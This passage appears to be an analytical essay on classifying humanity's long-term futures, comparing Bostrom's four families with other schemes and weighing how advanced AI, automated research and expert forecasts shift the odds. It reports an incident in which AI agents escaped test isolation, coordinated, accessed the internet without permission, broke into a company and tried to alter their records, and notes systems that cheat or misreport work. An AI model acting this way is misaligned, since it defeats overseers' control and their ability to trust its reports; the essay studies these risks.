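Humanity might stop developing its most powerful technologies for a few centuries or millennia to decide what to do with them. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have discussed such a period, which they call the *long reflection*. It would not be a plateau, because Bostrom holds that relinquishment can produce a plateau only if it is permanent.

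The scheme would therefore classify the future by what happened after the halt. A civilization that paused for 1,000 years and then became posthuman would be in the same family as one that never paused, since the pause would be only a hundredth of Bostrom's horizon. On the graph, the pause would be a short flat stretch with no apparent consequences, even though it might be the most important event in the civilization's history if people used it to avoid a tyranny or a fatal mistake.

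A halt would look exactly like a plateau while it lasted, but people would still be able to resume development. For that, they would need to keep the relevant knowledge and remain in charge, and no institution could have the power to forbid development forever. A population that had lost its influence to AI systems could not call a halt, and if the systems stopped development, the people would have no say in when it started again.

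The halt could also come after humanity has become posthuman. A civilization that cured ageing and then paused for 5,000 years to reflect would be posthuman for the whole pause. Its members might reflect better, because the people who started the discussion could live to finish it, or worse, because they might never change their minds.

### What other classifications sort

Some of these gaps are smaller in other classifications, but each of those was built for a different purpose.

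In 2013, Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. *Extinction* means dying out before technological maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In *flawed realisation*, it reaches maturity in a way that is hopelessly and irreversibly bad, and in *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them. This scheme leaves out futures that go well, because they are not catastrophes. It also uses technological maturity as its dividing line, where the 2009 scheme used the posthuman condition. A humanity that cured ageing and then never invented anything else would therefore count as posthumanity in the 2009 scheme and as permanent stagnation in the 2013 one.

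*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts civilization's possible futures into four categories: *status quo* trajectories, which stay broadly similar to the present; *catastrophe* trajectories, in which some event does significant harm; *technological transformation*, in which radical breakthroughs change civilization's course; and *astronomical* trajectories, in which civilization expands beyond the Earth. The categories overlap because they are defined by different kinds of things, namely a condition, an event, a cause and a place. A civilization could suffer a catastrophe, recover, transform itself and then settle the galaxy. The catastrophe category also varies in scope, as a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directed, describes it more narrowly as trajectories in which civilization collapses.

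Baum and colleagues conclude that the status quo is unlikely to persist into the distant future, especially because of long-term astronomical processes. This supports Bostrom's doubts about plateaus, but only over very long periods. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the slowly changing Sun is no reason to expect a plateau to end within 100,000 years.

Dator collected images of the future from government plans, political speeches, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students, and concluded that they fell into four groups "and no more". In *continued growth*, the economy keeps expanding. *Collapse* leads to extinction or to a lower stage of development. In *discipline*, people give up endless growth and organize their lives around some deeper set of values. In *transformation*, technology turns humanity into something posthuman and carries intelligent life into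 space. *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009) calls the second group "collapse/decline", which also covers the slow decline missing from Bostrom's families.

The piles are tools for workshops, which usually look 20 to 50 years ahead. At a 2006 event in Hawaii, over 500 people spent 45 minutes in a room built to resemble one future and then 45 minutes in another. The aim was to make people question the assumption that the future will be a continuation of the present. This helps to explain Dator's surprising claim that all four futures are equally likely in the long run. He offers no calculation to support the claim, and it is more useful as an instruction to take each future seriously than as a forecast.

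Dator's success in sorting so many images of the future is weak evidence that his categories cover every possible future. It shows what people tend to imagine, and whoever sorts the images decides how broad each category is. Dator himself excludes "flat" images, in which the future is essentially the same as the past, because they belonged to societies that hardly changed. But one of Bostrom's two plateau lines represents exactly this kind of future.

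| Classification | Category | Nearest of the four families | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2013 | Extinction | Extinction | Leaves out extinction after maturity |
| | Permanent stagnation | Plateau and recurrent collapse | Includes posthuman civilizations that stop short of maturity |
| | Flawed realisation | Posthumanity | Covers only bad outcomes |
| | Subsequent ruination | Extinction, or wherever the survivors end up | Requires good prospects first |
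| Baum and colleagues | Status quo | Plateau near today's level | No clear place for a much higher plateau |
| | Catastrophe | Extinction and recurrent collapse | Includes single disasters that people recover from |
| | Technological transformation | Posthumanity | Need not meet any posthuman criterion |
| | Astronomical | None | Concerns where people live |
| Dator | Continued growth | None | Must eventually stop or cross the boundary |
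| | Collapse | Extinction and recurrent collapse | Need not repeat |
| | Discipline | Plateau | May be temporary, and need not stop technology |
| | Transformation | Posthumanity | Includes expansion into space |

Expansion into space is the clearest omission from Bostrom's scheme. Whether life from Earth will colonize the galaxy is one of his fundamental questions, but settlement alone does not change the trajectory he plots on his graph. A civilization with levelled-off technology, ordinary 80-year lives and 8 billion people on each planet could settle 125 planets and still be on a plateau. Settling a 126th would take its population past a trillion and make it posthuman, even if life on the other 125 stayed the same.

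### Adding a family or an axis

Adding families for the futures that do not fit would be the simplest repair, but families for disempowerment, division and expansion would overlap, as the trajectories of Baum and colleagues do, because one civilization could have all three features. A family called "everything else" would make the scheme exhaustive but would not describe the futures in it.

A second axis could instead show how good each future is. This would separate the best posthuman futures from the worst, which are now in the same family, and would place the catastrophes Bostrom described in 2013 alongside the futures that go well. But people would disagree about where to put almost every line. Readers would place a comfortable plateau anywhere from near the top to near the bottom, so the graph would mostly reflect the values of whoever drew it.

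An axis for control is more promising. It could show how far people can decide what happens to them and change course later. Kulveit and colleagues suggest possible measurements, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision. Such data would be hard to collect and harder to combine, but technological development has no agreed unit either.

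Using control as a criterion would distinguish relative disempowerment from a posthuman future that people govern, and a temporary halt from a plateau that nobody can leave. It would not determine how good a future was, since people in full control can treat one another terribly. The criterion would also have to specify *whose* control counts, because if a dictator ruled through obedient machines, a human would be in control but most people would not. Divided futures would still need a separate line for each group, and futures of endless change would still have to be described by the time spent in each condition.

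The four families are a good enough rough guide to questions purely about survival and technology, such as whether civilization is likely to remain below the posthuman boundary for 100,000 years. They help little in deciding which posthuman future to aim for, so the extra axis is worth the added complexity for that question.

The extra axis also raises a problem that the original graph cannot show. If people can always lose control but never regain it, the reasoning about exit probabilities applies to control as well. If the chance of losing it were, for illustration, 1 per cent each century, people would almost certainly lose it within 100,000 years. To keep control that long, they would have to make it steadily harder to lose or make sure they could win it back.

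## How advanced AI changes the odds

Advanced AI could shorten the time that civilization spends in the human condition and change the odds that this period ends in extinction rather than posthumanity. The table uses invented figures to show the two effects separately.

| | Extinction, per century | Posthumanity, per century | Average wait | Eventual split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1% | 1% | 50 centuries | 50 to 50 |
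| Faster only | 10% | 10% | 5 centuries | 50 to 50 |
| Better direction only | 0.4% | 1.6% | 50 centuries | 20 to 80 |
| Faster, with a better direction | 10% | 40% | 2 centuries | 20 to 80 |

In the last row, the risk of extinction in the next century is ten times higher than at the start, yet humanity is less than half as likely to eventually die out. Someone who cares only about people alive today might reject a change that someone who cares about all later generations would welcome.

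AI's effect might also be brief. If the odds were 10 and 40 per cent for one century and then went back to 1 per cent each, half of all histories would still be in the human condition at the end of it. The eventual split would be 35 to 65.

### How AI could cause extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from two other permanent outcomes. In irreversible civilizational collapse, people survive but can never restore the capacity for a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and rich but have no realistic way to regain influence over their future.

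Advanced AI could cause a disaster in at least four ways, none of which requires a conscious or hostile machine. An AI system might pursue an objective that its makers did not intend. A person might give an obedient system a harmful task. An organization might deploy a system carelessly because so many people share responsibility that nobody checks the whole. Or companies and states might cut back on testing for fear of falling behind their rivals.

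A disaster would normally have to get through several stages before it killed everyone. It must have effects outside the computer, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, wreck civilization and then overcome every remaining means of survival. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each stage needs its own evidence. They write the chance of a permanent loss through catastrophe as

*P* = *p*(1 − *Q*)

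where *p* is the chance that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes. They give no numbers. Someone who put *p* at 20 per cent and *Q* at 95 per cent would get 1 per cent. To get 10 per cent with the same *p*, they would have to believe that half of all such catastrophes were permanent. Disempowerment can also happen gradually, without a catastrophe, so its probability has to be added separately.

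Killing the last survivors is the hardest stage to explain, because people live in scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Rodriguez found extinction fairly unlikely even in her worst case, but she assumed that each group of survivors would live or die independently of the others. That assumption would fail if an AI system kept working against people after the disaster, because it could search for the remaining groups one by one. This is a good reason to worry more about extinction from AI than from nuclear war, but only if the system could keep its power stations and machines running without human help.

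There is already some evidence for the early stages. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident involving about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation, but they coordinated on a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident shows that agents can escape containment and work together, but it provides very little evidence about whether a system could kill scattered survivors.

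Researchers disagree about whether AI could physically cause human extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares suggests a system might create its own organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that an attempt would more likely fail, because many delicate steps have to happen in the right order. He says drug design would be very easy if such work were simple. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be open to disproof.

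Xing's objection is strong against systems like today's. It is weaker against the system Soares and Larsen have in mind, which would be far better at biology than any human team and could fail many times and try again, as long as the failures went unnoticed. However, nobody knows whether such a system will exist.

### Collapse, defence and recovery

An attack or an accident could bring down civilization without killing everyone. If electricity, water and payments all relied on the same AI model, one faulty update might stop all three at once. Sienicki and Sienicki call this common-mode failure and distinguish it from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next, as when a power cut stops the water pumps. AI could also make war more likely if it left commanders less time to check whether an apparent attack was real.

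AI can help defenders as well as attackers, but not equally in every field. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace more easily in computer security, where both sides use software and can act quickly. Defence is harder in biology because, even if AI speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines, people still have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each patient, while a virus copies itself. The danger is greater if AI systems become good at biology before their developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

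AI might help people rebuild after a collapse. A model stored on a laptop with a solar panel could explain how to make glass, including the simple early steps that Dartnell says modern books leave out. This would be most useful in the first few decades, before the computers failed. But if a society had left farming and repairs to machines before the collapse, fewer survivors would know how to do them. Rodriguez is optimistic partly because so many people today are subsistence farmers, and that number might fall a long way in a rich, automated world.

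AI seems unlikely to cause endless collapse. To keep the cycle going, it would have to ruin every advanced civilization without ever killing everyone or helping anyone become posthuman, and a technology that powerful would probably not avoid both outcomes every time. AI would, however, respond to development much as Bostrom's homeostatic mechanism has to, because it appears only when civilization is highly developed and most of it would disappear once the chip factories closed.

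Whether advanced AI improves the odds depends largely on how much it shortens the path to posthumanity and how much it raises the risk along the way. In the earlier example, about 13 in 100 civilizations survived 200 years at a 1 per cent yearly risk of destruction and became posthuman. If AI halved the time to 100 years, about 37 in 100 would succeed. If it also doubled the yearly risk to 2 per cent, only about 13 in 100 would succeed, the same as without AI.

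### Automated research and automated enforcement

AI could end a plateau caused by a shortage of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts in AI research at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

Jones's model gives a rough idea of the effect this might have if AI could replace researchers in every field. If β is 3 and knowledge is initially growing by 1 per cent a year, a constant population would take about 3,300 years to raise its knowledge 4.6-fold. A hundred times the research effort would cut that to 33 years, by which time growth would have slowed back to 1 per cent a year. The gain would be smaller in practice, because some experiments can't be finished until cells grow or patients recover.

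AI could also make a plateau easier to enforce, because AI systems might be able to watch billions of computers, which human inspectors could never do. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the main functions of a state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Such a regime could then become locked in.

Nobody can use advanced AI to enforce a plateau until that AI exists, and by then other technologies might already have made civilization posthuman.

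Even a small chance of an enforced plateau matters over long periods. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that AI leads to the odds in the last row of the first table, and a 5 per cent chance that it leads to an enforced plateau with a 0.01 per cent chance of ending each century. About seven in ten histories would leave the human condition within two centuries. But the average wait to leave it would be about 500 centuries, ten times as long as under the starting odds, because the few enforced plateaus would last so long. After 100,000 years, about 4.5 per cent of histories would still be on a plateau, compared with practically none under the starting odds.

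AI might therefore make a plateau both less likely and more durable if one occurs.

### Ageing, minds and brain emulation

Chan and colleagues think very rapid AI progress could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades. A treatment that stopped ageing would be enough to meet Bostrom's definition of posthumanity if nearly everyone received it.

AI might quickly suggest a treatment that raises life expectancy to 500 years, but people would still have to test it. The test could take far less than 500 years, because life expectancy is calculated from current death rates. In rich countries, roughly one in twenty 80-year-olds dies each year. If 10,000 of them took the treatment and it worked, about 20 would die in the first year instead of 500. A one-year trial could detect an effect that large, but people would need a longer one to learn whether it lasts.

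Raising human intelligence would probably take longer. Even if AI quickly identified the relevant genes, changes made to embryos would not show their full effect until the children grew up, and Bostrom's criterion requires a large fraction of the population to benefit. Drugs or implants could help adults sooner, but none available now comes close to his threshold.

Brain emulation, or uploading, needs detailed images of a brain, a map of its wiring and a model of how each part behaves. AI already helps with the map. In 2024, a large collaboration published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which software had traced and people had corrected. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's 140,000 or so. Automated researchers could probably speed up the tracing and modelling more than the physical work of slicing and scanning tissue.

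Advances in biology would make both extinction and posthumanity easier to bring about, since they could help people design diseases as well as cures. A cure for ageing would not protect anyone from an engineered virus, so the order in which the technologies arrive affects which outcome is more likely. Governments could try to influence that order. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes and access to computing power for safety research and for treatments of neglected diseases. They also suggest limiting how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period, which would affect how soon humanity reaches either outcome as well as which one it reaches.

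### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

All these effects would come much sooner if AI systems could rapidly improve their successors. Chan and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion when it compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software improvements because a company can use a better program almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

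AI systems already do much of the work of AI research and development. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. With only high-level human supervision, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. These are Anthropic's own figures. The best systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, but they still sometimes cheat, misreport their work or get stuck on problems that experienced researchers can solve.

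Whether this leads to an explosion depends on *r*, the return to research effort. If *r* is below 1 once AI does all the research, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the automated workforce improves, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress is steady, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months.

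Several constraints could slow AI progress. The supply of new text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace after 2028, though AI systems can learn some skills, such as coding, by checking their own attempts. A large training run can take three months or more. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Nobody knows whether those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

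Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is strong enough now. By *self-sustaining acceleration* they mean that AI systems alone would keep speeding up AI progress, with no more people or training computers. This requires

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

The estimated return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on improving it have both roughly tripled each year. The estimated gain from better algorithms is about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. The research gain therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent for each extra point on the index, but the rough estimate is only 9 per cent.

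With those figures, the product is about 0.6. An improvement worth 10 units would lead to about 6 more, then 3 to 4 more, and so on, until the total approached about 24. Feedback of that strength speeds up progress but doesn't sustain it.

The estimate could easily be wrong. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research resources may be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. If they grew ninefold a year instead of threefold, while algorithms improved at the same pace, the return to research would be only one half and the required gain would be about 31 per cent. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the research gain is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

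Chan and colleagues also say that AI has not reached the threshold, but they cite the Cunningham paper for this, so the two papers are not independent. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about what happens after full automation, which neither group could observe. Some of Chan's co-authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, which gives them unusually good knowledge of the field and a stake in how people see it.

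The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is more sceptical. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he notes that some experimental systems can already rewrite themselves in ways that improve their ability to make further changes, but he argues that this does not by itself show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way. He is right about those systems, so measurements of the whole research process are more informative.

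### Whether the effects will spread slowly

Fast progress inside AI companies need not transform the rest of the world quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broader ones that most economic work requires. Progress in the narrow capabilities could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the broader ones.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting people to adopt those products, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organizations change. For example, they note that factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

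The economic evidence so far fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Even Chan and colleagues accept that superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

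Slow adoption of AI is a strong reason not to expect a posthuman condition within a decade or two, but it protects less against disaster. A new treatment can't lengthen many lives until hospitals and regulators accept it, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone outside OpenAI to adopt them. Slow adoption could therefore delay AI's benefits more than some of its dangers. It would help against other dangers, such as society becoming dependent on fragile AI systems.

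A delay in the spread of AI matters little in itself over Bostrom's horizon of 100,000 years. If AI took 80 years to spread instead of 20, the extra 60 years would be less than a thousandth of that period. The delay would matter mainly if people used it to make the technology safer.

### What experts forecast

Several recent surveys deal with AI's arrival or its dangers. The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives results from the round published in September 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a panel run by MIT researchers, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a poll by the news site Cybernews.

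| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| | | Year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| | | Year by which there is an even chance that machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
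| MIT, in IDM | 272 experts, late 2025 | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 of them |
| Cybernews, in Playtech.ro | 103 AI researchers, 1–9 October 2026 | When AI will match a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | Already 22%, within two years 24%, in three to five years 19% |

The AI Impacts figure of 10 per cent covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). A researcher who answered 10 per cent might have thought nearly all of that risk was disempowerment. The figure is also a median, and researchers disagreed deeply, with answers ranging from 0 to 100 per cent.

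The median answer to this question was 5 per cent in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task has also moved closer, from 2059 in the 2022 round to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But the forecast date for automating all occupations is 56 years later, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view, since a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job.

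AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10 per cent. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. But the answers predate most of the recent growth in automated AI research, and staff at the leading companies were probably under-represented.

Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question, but their agreement with the researchers is not independent evidence, because the models probably learned from published polls.

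The MIT panel was asked about disasters much smaller than extinction or global collapse. It counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so a high probability of a catastrophe by this definition implies little about the probability of extinction or global collapse.

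In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with good records, asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article introduces the survey by concluding that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are still disturbingly high. About 830 million deaths would meet the survey's threshold and leave more than seven billion people alive, so its result isn't a forecast of extinction. According to IDM, an earlier tournament run by the institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent.

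Another of the Forecasting Research Institute's results is easy to misread. The average expert on its panel predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid scenario, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. The institute reworded the finding after a critic objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Some individuals give much higher figures. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, thought a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Spread evenly, that is about 1 per cent a year, roughly 150 times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious upper limit on the annual risk of natural extinction. If the risk stayed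 that high for a century, humanity would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving.

Forecasts of arrival dates vary just as much. In the Cybernews poll, 22 per cent thought AI had already reached the level described, but 52 per cent said reaching it would require a fundamental breakthrough. The poll had only 103 respondents, so these percentages are rough. The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. Its November 2026 forecast, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

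None of these forecasts covers all four of Bostrom's families. They leave out a permanent plateau and endlessly recurring collapse, and those that date human-level AI do not predict when posthumanity would arrive. A forecast of all four would need a fixed horizon, such as 100,000 years, and separate questions about extinction and disempowerment. It would also need a category for futures outside the four families, so that respondents would not have to assign a disempowered humanity to one of them.
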